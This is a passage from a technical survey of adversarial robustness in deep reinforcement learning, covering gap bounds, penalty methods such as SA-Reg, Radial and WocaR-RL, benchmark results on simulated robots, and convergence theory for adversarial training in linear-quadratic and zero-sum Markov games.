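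| $\gamma$ | Constant of 2020 | Corrected constant | Largest possible gap | Bound informative if average distance is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 182 | 200 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 0.99 | 19,802 | 20,000 | 200 | 0.01 |

The correction is only 1 per cent at $\gamma = 0.99$, but without it the theorem is false. A machine that is either running or broken provides a counterexample. While it runs, the right action earns a reward of 1 and keeps it running, and the wrong action earns −1 and breaks it. Once broken, it gives a reward of −1 at every step forever. The agent always acts correctly when it reads "running", but when it reads "broken" it takes the wrong action with probability 0.1, and the adversary may show that reading at any time. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the natural return is 2. The return under attack solves $V = 0.9(1 + 0.5V) - 0.2$, which gives about 1.27. The gap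 of 0.73 exceeds the old bound of 0.6 but not the corrected bound of 0.8. As the probability of a mistake shrinks, the ratio of the gap to the corrected bound approaches 1, so no smaller constant would be valid in general.

Replacing the maximum with an average often tightens the bound more than improving the constant does. If false readings completely change the agent's actions in states that take up 0.1 per cent of its discounted time, and change nothing elsewhere, then at $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 20 with the average and 20,000 with the maximum, which is a hundred times the largest possible gap.

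Even the average distance is hard to keep below 0.01. Suppose a policy draws a motor command from a normal distribution whose mean depends on the observation. The distance stays below 0.01 only if false readings move the mean by less than 2.5 per cent of the standard deviation. Users often switch off the randomness after training, and the natural returns that Andam and colleagues report come from such deterministic policies. The distance between two different fixed commands is 1, however close they are. For a deterministic policy with continuous actions, the bound is therefore uninformative unless false readings leave the command exactly unchanged almost all the time.

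### What the three penalties compute

A penalty on $D(s)$ requires the network's output for every reading in $B(s)$, and there are infinitely many. Convex relaxation computes a range that is certain to contain all these outputs. Suppose two sensors read 1.0 and 0.5, each with an error of up to 0.1, and a unit in the first layer computes twice the first reading minus the second. Its value must lie between $2 \times 0.9 - 0.6 = 1.2$ and $2 \times 1.1 - 0.4 = 1.8$. The software computes such ranges layer by layer, up to the output. More precise versions enclose each nonlinear unit between two straight lines, which gives narrower ranges. The calculation takes only a constant factor longer than running the network once.

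The range can be much too wide because the method may ignore dependencies between units. If two units both copy a reading between 0.9 and 1.1 and the next layer subtracts one from the other, the result is always 0, but treating their ranges as independent gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2.

SA-Reg, the penalty of Zhang and colleagues, uses these ranges to limit how far the action distribution can shift. The total variation distance is awkward to compute, so they bound it by the KL divergence, using $D_{\mathrm{TV}} \le \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$. For normally distributed motor commands with means $\mu_i$ and fixed variances $\sigma_i^2$, the penalty in one state is

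$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \frac{\max\big[(\underline{\mu}_i - \mu_i)^2,\; (\overline{\mu}_i - \mu_i)^2\big]}{\sigma_i^2}$$

where $\underline{\mu}_i$ and $\overline{\mu}_i$ are the ends of the computed range. Zhang and colleagues also offered a search for the worst reading by noisy gradient steps. The noise is essential because the gradient is zero at the true reading, where the search starts. Andam and colleagues report that an error in the original code left the steps far too small early in training, and that most later codebases inherited it.

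Radial, from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020), accounts for whether a change of action does harm. Ordinary PPO makes an action more likely if its advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is positive, meaning its return is higher than the policy's average in that state. Radial computes the same loss but gives every better-than-average action the lowest probability that any permitted reading could produce, and every other action the highest. It therefore doesn't penalize an agent for switching between two equally good actions because of a false reading, whereas SA-Reg penalizes this heavily.

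Neither method takes account of an attack that continues over later steps. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, illustrate the omission with two routes home, one of which, like the narrow bridge in fog, is dangerous however steady the agent is, because it passes close to a bomb. Their method, WocaR-RL, therefore trains a second network to estimate the worst-case value of each action, by repeatedly applying

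$$(TQ)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')} Q(s',a')\Big]$$

where $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ contains the actions that some permitted reading can make a deterministic policy choose in $s'$. The operator is a contraction, and its fixed point is the true worst-case value. Convex relaxation supplies a set that contains $A_{\mathrm{adv}}(s')$ and may be larger, so an exact solution would err on the low side. The agent then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. The estimate uses transitions from ordinary training, so no attacker has to collect runs of its own. The full method also includes an SA-Reg penalty, weighted by how much a wrong action could cost in each state.

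A cruder bound on sensitivity uses only the network's weights. In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) multiply the sizes of the weight matrices to limit how fast the output can change, then insert the result into the gap bound with the uncorrected constant of 2020. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, can only lower this product. The theorem therefore covers the bound and not the gap itself, although they conclude that pruning never makes a policy less robust. For example, if one of the two weights in the subtraction is pruned from the network with two identical units, the output begins to follow the reading, so sensitivity rises while the bound falls. Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be loose. Their experiments are better evidence for moderate pruning, which often improved robustness on three simulated robots without much loss of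 natural return.

### Three bounds from one inequality

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) contains a general inequality for the difference in return between two policies. It holds for any function of the state that one cares to insert, and Andam and colleagues derive a bound for each penalty by choosing a different function. Inserting zero gives the corrected SA-Reg bound. Inserting the natural value function gives

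$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi^{\mathrm{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big] + \frac{2\gamma \max|A^\pi|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D(s)\big]$$

Radial minimises the first term, apart from a limit that PPO puts on each update. This term measures how bad the attacked actions are in the states that the agent normally visits. The second is the SA-Reg term, which accounts for the attack also changing which states come next. Radial's pessimistic probabilities need not add up to 1, since the lowest probability of one action and the highest of another may require different false readings. Using them can only make the first term larger, so the bound remains valid. The bound is at least as tight as the SA-Reg bound whenever the largest advantage does not exceed the largest reward. It can be much looser near a cliff, where one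 action can lose a hundred later rewards.

For WocaR-RL they insert the negative of the worst-case value and obtain

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le -\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi,\, a \sim \pi}\big[A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}(s,a)\big] + \frac{4R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D(s)\big]$$

where $A^\pi_{\mathrm{wc}}$ is the advantage under attack. This adds nothing to the SA-Reg bound. By the performance difference lemma, the first term on the right is exactly minus the gap. Writing $G$ for the gap, the inequality reads $G \le -G + 2b$, where $b$ is the SA-Reg bound, and this is the same as $G \le b$. So it cannot explain why WocaR-RL works, or why SA-Reg helps it.

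Another of their theorems is closer to the aim of WocaR-RL because it bounds the change in worst-case return when a policy $\pi_k$ is updated to $\pi$. The lower bound includes the worst-case advantage of the new actions and subtracts penalties for the new policy's sensitivity and its distance from the old one. The bound is negative even for an update that changes nothing, unless the agent already ignores false readings in the states it visits, so it cannot show that an ordinary small update is safe.

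### A weight that adjusts itself

In the usual loss, a fixed weight $\lambda$ decides how much robustness counts. Andam and colleagues instead maximise the natural return subject to a limit on the gap:

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) - J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \le \eta\,|J(\pi_k)|$$

where $\pi_k$ is the current policy and $\eta$ is the fraction of its return that the user is willing to lose. They replace the unknown gap by one of their upper bounds. After each batch of runs, $\lambda$ rises if the bound exceeds the limit and falls otherwise. The SA-Reg bound gives the method RaC-SA, and the Radial bound gives RaC-Radial. A third method, RaC-Mono, requires the worst-case return not to fall from one update to the next.

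If training satisfied the constraint exactly, the user would have a guarantee, but the SA-Reg bound makes the constraint very hard to satisfy. Suppose every reward is close to 1, so that the return at $\gamma = 0.99$ is about 100. A tolerance of 20 per cent then permits a gap of 20, and the bound guarantees this only if the average distance is below 0.001. The program also departs from the theory. It takes $R_{\max}$ to be the largest absolute reward in the runs collected under the current policy, omits the terms for the change of policy between updates, rescales the gradients and caps $\lambda$. If the bound never falls below the limit, $\lambda$ rises to the cap and stays there, so it acts as a fixed weight again.

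The trained agents can lose more return than the tolerance $\eta$ allows. RaC-SA with $\eta$ at 10 per cent lost 33 per cent of its return on the simulated robot Walker2d, and RaC-Radial with 20 per cent lost 43 per cent on Hopper. On HalfCheetah, RaC-SA lost under 4 per cent with a tolerance of 50 per cent. These are returns per episode of deterministic policies, whereas the constraint uses discounted returns, but $\eta$ is clearly a setting to tune rather than a guaranteed limit on the loss. A stricter tolerance can even lower the return under attack. On HalfCheetah, RaC-Radial's return against one type of attacker was 4,680 with a tolerance of 20 per cent and only 888 with 10 per cent.

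### Results against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues trained every agent for 2 million steps with the same small network. They attacked each one with 1,296 attackers that choose a harmful action and search for a reading that causes it (PA-AD), 600 that choose the false reading directly (SA-RL), and 432 that use a learned estimate of action values (Robust Sarsa). The permitted error was 0.15 on HalfCheetah, 0.075 on Hopper and 0.05 on Walker2d. Each cell in the table gives the natural return and then the lowest return under attack. The results for Advis and the two ATLA methods come from the same team's importance-sampling paper, which used the same network size, attackers and number of training steps.

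| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| WocaR-RL without SA-Reg | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Radial + SA-Reg | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL + SA-Reg | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC-SA | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
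| RaC-Radial | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5,335 / 4,670 | 2,782 / 1,157 | 4,434 / 1,603 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |
| SA-ATLA (attack-driven) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA (attack-driven) | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |

Adding SA-Reg improved both Radial and WocaR-RL on all three robots. On Walker2d, SA-Reg, Radial and WocaR-RL each collapsed when used alone, but combining SA-Reg with either of the other two kept more than 85 per cent of the return. The benefit of combining penalties is an experimental finding that the bounds do not predict, since in theory SA-Reg alone is enough to shrink the gap. The result also helps reconcile the table with Liang and colleagues, who reported a worst-case return 20 per cent above PA-ATLA's on a walking robot, because they tested WocaR-RL together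 with its SA-Reg part.

A constrained method has the highest return under attack on HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but the comparison somewhat favours constrained methods because the team reported only the agent that did best against the attackers for each method, and constrained methods had more settings to search over. The returns also vary widely. Under the strongest type of attack, RaC-Radial's return on Walker2d had a standard deviation of 1,333.

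### Estimating the worst case from ordinary runs

The gap bounds add up one-step distances and assume the worst about everything that follows. Advis, short for adversarial importance sampling, instead estimates the worst-case return over several steps. Andam and colleagues take $N$ runs from ordinary training and give more weight to those that an attack would make more likely:

$$\hat J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big[\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big] R(\tau_i)$$

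Here $R(\tau_i)$ is the return of run $i$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that produced it. The numerator comes from Radial's pessimistic probabilities, so the method needs neither a trained attacker nor a second value network.

The product makes the estimate unstable. If an attack lowers the probability of each action by a tenth, a run of 50 steps keeps only 0.5 per cent of its original weight. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of each run, limit or rescale the weights, and increase the permitted error gradually during training.

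The estimate is also not a bound. It can be too low, because a single false reading may not be able to produce all the pessimistic probabilities at once, or too high, because Radial scores actions by their value without an attack, whereas a real adversary can plan ahead. Advis had the best attacked return on Hopper, and on all three robots it did better than the other methods did when used alone. On Walker2d, however, SA-Reg failed badly against a few attackers but did better than Advis when the team averaged over more than the worst 2 per cent.

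### Low sensitivity and attack-driven training

Low sensitivity is sufficient for a small gap but not necessary. For example, a robot might step first with its left foot after one reading and with its right foot after another. The distance between its actions would be 1 and the bound 20,000, yet the gap could be zero. The smallest gap also doesn't always go with the highest worst-case return, as Radial's results on HalfCheetah show. Finally, low sensitivity limits the gap only for readings in $B(s)$. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that agents trained with SA-Reg or Radial coped worse than ordinary agents with changes in the brightness, contrast or rotation of their input.

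The bounds do not explain why training against an attacker should work. They hold for every policy, however it was trained, and do not imply that such training reduces a policy's sensitivity. The training may instead teach the agent to take the route away from the bomb, which improves the worst-case return even if the agent reacts to false readings as strongly as before.

The two approaches work on opposite sides of the worst-case return. For any learned adversary $\nu$,

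$$J(\pi) - \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^\pi}\big[D(s)\big] \;\le\; J(\pi^{\mathrm{wc}}) \;\le\; J(\pi \text{ against } \nu)$$

SA-Reg raises the left-hand side, but the constant is too large for this to guarantee a good worst case. Attack-driven training, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, raises the right-hand side, which guarantees a good worst case only if the learned adversary is close to the strongest one. The return of SA-ATLA, which is trained this way, fell from 5,401 to 343 on HalfCheetah under the strongest of the 2,328 attackers.

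## Does alternating training reach the robust policy?

Alternating training provably reaches the robust policy in linear systems with quadratic costs, and comes close to it in games with finitely many states, if the adversary finds a best or nearly best reply before each small step the agent takes. The linear result also needs a suitable starting policy. When the agent and adversary learn at similar speeds, training can cycle forever or destabilise the system, even with exact gradients. Regularising the game can stop the cycling. None of these proofs covers neural networks.

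### Danskin's theorem and its conditions

Let $\theta$ be the agent's parameters, and let $W(\theta) = \min_{\nu \in N} J(\theta,\nu)$ be its worst-case return over a set $N$ of adversaries. The RARL loop never computes the gradient of $W$. It freezes one adversary and follows the gradient of $J(\theta,\nu)$. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 gives conditions under which the two gradients agree. Suppose that $N$ is compact (closed and bounded, in the simplest case) and that $J$ and its gradient in $\theta$ are continuous. If the parameters move in a direction $d$, the worst-case return then changes at the rate

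$$W'(\theta; d) = \min_{\nu \in N^*(\theta)} \big\langle \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\nu),\, d \big\rangle$$

where $N^*(\theta)$ contains the adversaries that do the most damage at $\theta$. If there is only one, called $\nu^*$, then $\nabla W(\theta) = \nabla_\theta J(\theta,\nu^*)$. The strongest adversary changes as $\theta$ moves, but $\nu^*$ already minimises the return, so this change has no first-order effect and the agent may ignore it.

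When two adversaries do equal damage, a gradient step against only one of them can lower the worst-case return. Suppose that a walking robot has two parameters, its lean to the left and the stiffness of its legs, and that pushes from the left and from the right do equal damage. A unit of lean raises the return against the left push by 2 and lowers the return against the right push by 1. A unit of stiffness raises both by 1. The gradient of the return against the left push is therefore 2 for lean and 1 for stiffness. A step of 0.1 times this gradient raises the return against the left push by 0.5 but lowers the return against the right push by 0.1. The worst-case return therefore falls, although increasing stiffness alone would have raised it.

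*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which made adversarial training standard for image classifiers, concluded from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any worst attack gives an improvement if it isn't zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample that holds for every learning rate. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) attributes the flaw to relying on a single attack, since making a model less sensitive to one attack can make it more sensitive to others.

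Ties between worst attacks do little harm if the worst-case return is concave in the parameters. The gradient at any worst attack is then a valid subgradient, as in the version of the theorem that *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) uses. A small step along it brings the parameters closer to the best ones, even if the return briefly falls. An agent's return is generally not concave in its policy, so this guarantee does not carry over. Ties are also common in games where the agent must randomise, because the best mixture typically leaves the adversary indifferent between several replies.

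A learned adversary breaks other conditions too:

- The theorem needs the exact minimum, whereas RARL gives the adversary a fixed number of updates. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) shows that a suboptimal attack can give a useless direction, or none at all. A nearly optimal attack is no safer: if the right push in the example does very slightly more damage than the left, an adversary that settles on the left push is almost optimal but still teaches the robot to lean the wrong way.
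- RARL takes several agent updates against each frozen adversary. Even if that adversary was the strongest at the start, it may not be after the first update.
- The weights of an adversary's network have no upper limit, so the set of adversaries need not be compact and a strongest one may not exist.
- Common network components have kinks where the gradient jumps. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2021) concedes that the theorem's exact assumptions therefore fail for image classifiers. It still proves a convergence guarantee when a numerical criterion certifies that each attack is close to the worst, but a learned adversary in reinforcement learning usually comes with no such certificate.

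### A linear system with a quadratic cost

Even with exact gradients, RARL can fail on a system with a single state variable. Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied systems of the form

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ the agent's control and $w_t$ the adversary's disturbance. The agent minimises, and the adversary maximises, the expected total cost

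$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \big( x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t \big)$$

The positive definite matrices $Q$, $R_u$ and $R_w$ set the penalties on deviation, control and disturbance. The disturbance can be any size, but the adversary is penalized for it. Only the starting state is random, and there is no discounting.

Under standard assumptions, this game has an equilibrium in which both players' actions are linear in the state, with $u_t = -K^* x_t$ and $w_t = -L^* x_t$. The agent's equilibrium policy is also robust to nonlinear disturbances. The cost is neither convex in $K$ nor concave in $L$, but every point where both gradients vanish is an equilibrium, so gradient training cannot get stuck at a wrong solution. It can still leave the region where the cost is well defined.

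To find the worst case for a fixed gain $K$, let $P$ be the matrix for which the strongest disturbance produces a cost of $x_0^\top P x_0$. It solves the Riccati equation

$$P = Q + K^\top R_u K + (A-BK)^\top \tilde P\, (A-BK), \qquad \tilde P = P + PC\,(R_w - C^\top P C)^{-1} C^\top P$$

The gain $K$ meets the robust stability condition if the undisturbed system settles to zero and this equation has a smallest positive semidefinite solution, with $R_w - C^\top P C$ positive definite. The adversary then has a finite best reply, and the system remains stable under it. The condition is equivalent to $\|T(K)\|_\infty < 1$, where this norm measures the greatest factor by which the controlled system can amplify a disturbance, with both sides weighted by their prices. With a single state variable it equals

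$$\|T(K)\|_\infty = \frac{|C|\,\sqrt{Q + K^2 R_u}}{\sqrt{R_w}\;(1 - |A-BK|)}$$

### Two ways to lose stability

Zhang, Hu and Başar use the example $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. Without control, the state grows by a factor of 2.7 per step. The table gives this factor with control, as well as the worst-case cost from $x_0 = 1$. The middle row is the equilibrium.

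| Gain $K$ | Undisturbed factor $A - BK$ | $\lVert T(K)\rVert_\infty$ | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.6 | 0.63 | 1.33 | unlimited |
| −5.496 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 34.0 |
| −6.6 | −0.27 | 0.95 | 54.1 |

A designer might well begin with $K = -4.6$, since the undisturbed state shrinks by more than a third at every step. But the Riccati equation for this gain reduces to

$$0.0225\,P^2 - 1.749\,P + 45.95 = 0$$

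whose discriminant is about −1.08, so it has no real solution. The adversary's problem has no solution either. With $L = 2.467$, the disturbance raises the factor from 0.63 to 1, and the state never shrinks. At each step the agent then pays $22.2\,x^2$, while the adversary pays only $12.6\,x^2$, so the adversary's gain grows without limit. When the experimenters improved $L$ by gradient steps from zero, it moved straight towards this region.

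At $K = -6.6$ the equation does have a solution, $P \approx 54.1$, and the adversary's best reply is $L = -2.56$. Under this reply the state changes by a factor of −0.65 per step, so the system is stable. Now freeze the adversary and let the agent improve. The adversary pays $13.6\,x^2$ per step for its disturbance, so the cost from $x_0 = 1$ is

$$\frac{1 + K^2 - 13.6}{1 - (2.316 + 0.45K)^2}$$

As $K$ rises from −6.6, this cost keeps falling. It becomes negative at about $K = -3.55$, where the penalty on the adversary exceeds the agent's own costs, and goes to minus infinity at $K = -2.92$, where the system becomes unstable. The agent lowers its cost by letting the state grow, because the penalty on the frozen adversary grows with it. The paper's simulation ended in the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$.

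Both failures depend on an adversary whose force is penalized but uncapped. If the force were capped instead, as in the robots of Pinto and colleagues, a disturbance could not drive the state to infinity at $K = -4.6$, and the agent would have no penalty to exploit. A capped force can still knock over a walking robot, whose dynamics are nonlinear.

### A double loop that converges

The remedy that Zhang, Hu and Başar prove correct is to solve the adversary's problem before every agent step. For the current gain $K_n$, an inner loop starts from a harmless disturbance policy such as $L = 0$ and follows the natural gradient, which is the ordinary gradient rescaled by how much the state varies, until it reaches the best reply $L(K_n)$. The outer loop then takes one step:

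$$K_{n+1} = K_n - \eta\, \nabla_K C\big(K_n, L(K_n)\big)\, \Sigma^{-1}$$

Here $C(K,L)$ is the expected cost and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $\mathbb{E}[x_t x_t^\top]$ over time. If $K_0$ meets the robust stability condition and $\eta \le 1/(2\|R_u + B^\top \tilde P_{K_0} B\|)$, then every later gain also meets the condition, and $K_n$ converges to $K^*$ at a global rate of $O(1/N)$, where $N$ is the number of outer steps. The inner loop converges linearly, so each step removes at least a fixed fraction of the error.

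In the scalar system, starting at $K = -6.6$, the largest permitted step leads to $K = -5.78$ and lowers the worst-case cost from 54.1 to 35.0, close to the equilibrium's 34.0. The equilibrium gain then satisfies

$$31.2 \sum_t x_t^2 \;\le\; 34.0\, x_0^2 + 2.07 \sum_t w_t^2$$

for every sequence of disturbances, whether or not an adversary would have learned it. This is a real robustness guarantee, though it covers only disturbances that enter through $C$ and a system that is otherwise known and linear.

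The starting condition is demanding because only gains between about −6.66 and −4.95 meet the robust stability condition, whereas gains between about −8.22 and −3.78 stabilise the undisturbed system. The agent also can't tell from the cost that it is near the edge of the robust range. As $K$ falls towards −6.66, the worst-case cost rises only to about 65, and beyond that point it is infinite. In the ordinary problem without an adversary, the cost grows without limit near the edge of the stabilising range, which keeps gradient steps inside. Here the proof has to show that natural gradient steps stay inside the robust range without such a barrier.

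Sampling makes this harder, because an error in the gradient can push the gain past the edge. *Derivative-Free Policy Optimization for Linear Risk-Sensitive and Robust Control Design* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) proved that a method using only sampled runs keeps the gain at least a uniform distance from the edge and converges with finitely many samples. The result covers linear-quadratic problems with a fixed number of time steps.

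Zhang, Hu and Başar find a suitable starting gain by taking gradient steps to lower $\|T(K)\|_\infty$ until it is below 1. In simulation, this worked from an initial gain of −4.6, and alternating one step for each player then converged quickly. They leave a proof for this preparation to future work. Simultaneous steps of equal size also worked in most simulations that began from a robustly stabilising gain, but some schedules with several adversary steps per round failed from such a start. A NeurIPS reviewer of *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) asked whether classical robust control could find the policy directly, since the double loop assumes known matrices. It could, so the study is mainly valuable as a test of adversarial training on a problem whose answer is known.

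### Why alternation cycles

Training can fail even without instability. In matching pennies, the agent and the adversary each choose heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ. Let $p$ be the agent's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, and let $q$ be the same for the adversary. The agent's expected reward is $pq$, and its worst-case reward is $-|p|$, so the best policy is $p = 0$.

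Alternating gradient steps of size $\eta$ give

$$p \leftarrow p + \eta q, \qquad \text{then} \qquad q \leftarrow q - \eta p$$

These steps leave the quantity $p^2 + \eta pq + q^2$ unchanged, so the players circle the equilibrium without approaching it. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at $p = 0.5$, $q = 0$, one circuit takes about 63 rounds, and the agent's worst-case reward swings between 0 and −0.5 for as long as training continues. Simultaneous steps are worse, because each round multiplies $p^2 + q^2$ by $1 + \eta^2$ until the players hit the limits of their ranges. If both players switch to their best replies each round, the agent picks one side with certainty every time, so its worst-case reward is always −1.

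Three methods still get close to the robust policy. The first is to keep the average policy, which works in a matrix game because the average of $p$ over a circuit is close to 0. The second, a simple case of the double loop, is for the adversary to make its best reply in every round while the agent takes small steps. Whenever $p$ is positive, the adversary then plays tails, which pushes $p$ down by $\eta$, and the agent ends up within $\eta$ of the robust policy. The third is to penalise both players for extreme choices, by subtracting $\tau p^2/2$ from the agent's reward and $\tau q^2/2$ from the adversary's. With $\tau = 0.2$ and $\eta = 0.1$, even simultaneous steps shrink the distance to the equilibrium by about 1.5 per cent per round, to a twentieth of its initial value after 200 rounds. The penalties do not move the equilibrium of this symmetric game, but in most games they do, so training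 has to reduce them gradually.

### Finite zero-sum Markov games

Cycling also occurs in Markov games, where averaging the policies, the simplest fix in matrix games, no longer works. Averaging works in matrix games because the reward is linear in each player's policy, but a return over many steps is not linear. Suppose two policies each cross a town by a different route, and each would take a wrong turn on the other's route. A policy that averages their action probabilities takes a wrong turn half the time.

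Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, cite a 1990 result by Condon on simple Markov games. Even with exact values, training can cycle if both players use policy iteration or if both compute best responses. It converges if one player uses policy iteration and the other always plays its best response.

Daskalakis and colleagues prove a gradient version of this for finite games in which every step has some chance of ending the run. Each player observes only the states, its own actions and its rewards. The agent's step size is much smaller than the adversary's, roughly $\epsilon^{10.5}$ against $\epsilon^6$ for a target error of $\epsilon$, so the adversary has almost reached its best reply before the agent's policy changes noticeably. After a number of runs polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the game,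 the agent's worst-case return, averaged over its policies from each round of training, is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

The guarantee applies only to the agent, and only to its policy from a randomly chosen round, so the final policy may be worse. Halving the target error also requires dividing the agent's step size by about 1,450, which is impractical. The proof relies on gradient dominance, which means that against a fixed opponent, a policy with a very small gradient is close to a best reply. For this to hold, the distribution of starting states must put enough probability on the states that matter, because a player that never visits a state gets no gradient there.

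Two results from October 2026 concern the last policy. *Symmetric Policy Optimization for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Li, 2026) presents a method that treats both players alike and never computes a best reply. Each round evaluates the current pair of policies exactly, then solves a regularised matrix game in every state to get the next pair. Without regularisation, this procedure is known to cycle. Regularisation makes the value of each matrix game a smooth function of the estimated future returns, and the update is then Newton's method for the equilibrium value. Li lowers the regularisation in step with the error and proves convergence to within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium in $O(\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2)$ rounds. However, with two actions per player, an entropy penalty and $\gamma = 0.99$, the guaranteed rate halves the error only about every 150,000 rounds. The method also requires a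 known model of the game.

Zhang (2026), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*, drops that requirement. The two players learn along a single run without seeing each other's actions, and a regularisation term decreases more slowly whenever the value estimates lag behind. With high probability, the current policies' equilibrium error at every step $t$ is of order $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps, whereas the previous method for this setting needed more than 500 times as many. But with $\gamma = 0.99$ and two actions per player, the bound still takes more than $10^{20}$ steps to fall to 1, ignoring constants and logarithms, when returns can reach 100.

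The theorem also assumes that the players can get from any state to any other within a limited average time under any pair of policies. A robot that can fall and not get up violates this assumption, and so does one that learns to stand still. The assumption excludes many of the situations where people want robust agents.

| Method | What the players need | What converges | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
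| Double loop, linear-quadratic (Zhang, Hu and Başar) | Exact gradients, robustly stable start | Agent's last policy | $O(1/N)$ in outer steps |
| Unequal step sizes (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Own sampled runs | Agent's policies on average over rounds | Polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ |
| Symmetric policy iteration (Li) | Full knowledge of the game | Both last policies | $O(\log(1/\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)^2)$ rounds |
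| Adaptive regularisation (Zhang) | One run, every state always reachable | Both current policies | $t^{-1/4}$, up to logarithms |

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (2026) lists further results for two-player games, including fast convergence of the last policy with entropy regularisation and a rate of $1/T$ for averaged policies.

### Policy gradients in rectangular robust MDPs

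A rectangular robust MDP is a zero-sum Markov game, so these theorems also apply to it whenever that game is finite. The game is finite if the uncertainty set in each state is convex with finitely many corners, because the adversary then needs only the corners as actions. Randomising over them produces every other point in the set.

In such a game the adversary can compute its best reply exactly, and Daskalakis and colleagues note that their proof technique also covers gradient steps against exact best replies. By a standard analysis, the number of steps needed to bring the gradient of a smoothed worst-case return below $\epsilon$ grows as $1/\epsilon^4$. Gradient dominance then implies that a small gradient means a nearly optimal worst-case return. A policy-gradient method therefore cannot get stuck at a bad policy in such a game if the starting distribution covers the relevant states.

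The number of corners can be a problem. If the adversary chooses separately among 5 corners for each of 10 actions, it has $5^{10}$, or almost 10 million, combinations per state. Letting the adversary move after it sees the action reduces this to 5 choices for each state-action pair. Ball-shaped sets have infinitely many extreme points, so the finite-game theorem does not apply to them directly.

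### Random adversaries and stability constraints

A random adversary exposes the agent to many attacks instead of one. The designer can draw the adversary from earlier rounds or add noise to its updates. This idea has theoretical support in matrix games, where Robinson proved in 1951 that if each player replies to the average of the other's past play, the averages converge to an equilibrium. For supervised learning, *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) extends Danskin's theorem to an adversary that is a distribution of attacks. The extension needs extra assumptions because the set of distributions may not be compact. It also requires the worst distribution at every step, so it does not show that a few noisy updates are enough.

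A stability constraint limits what the players may do to the system during training. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, argue that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The adversary then distorts the data from which the agent learns, and can even make the agent less robust. Their constraint comes from the same control theory as the linear-quadratic study. In its usual form it requires a function $S$ of the state, never negative, such that

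$$S(x_{t+1}) - S(x_t) \;\le\; \kappa^2 \|w_t\|^2 - \|z_t\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the deviation the designer wants to keep small. Adding this up over a run cancels the intermediate values of $S$ and leaves

$$\sum_t \|z_t\|^2 \;\le\; S(x_0) + \kappa^2 \sum_t \|w_t\|^2$$

so the total deviation is limited by the total disturbance. In the scalar example, $S(x) = P x^2$ satisfies such an inequality.

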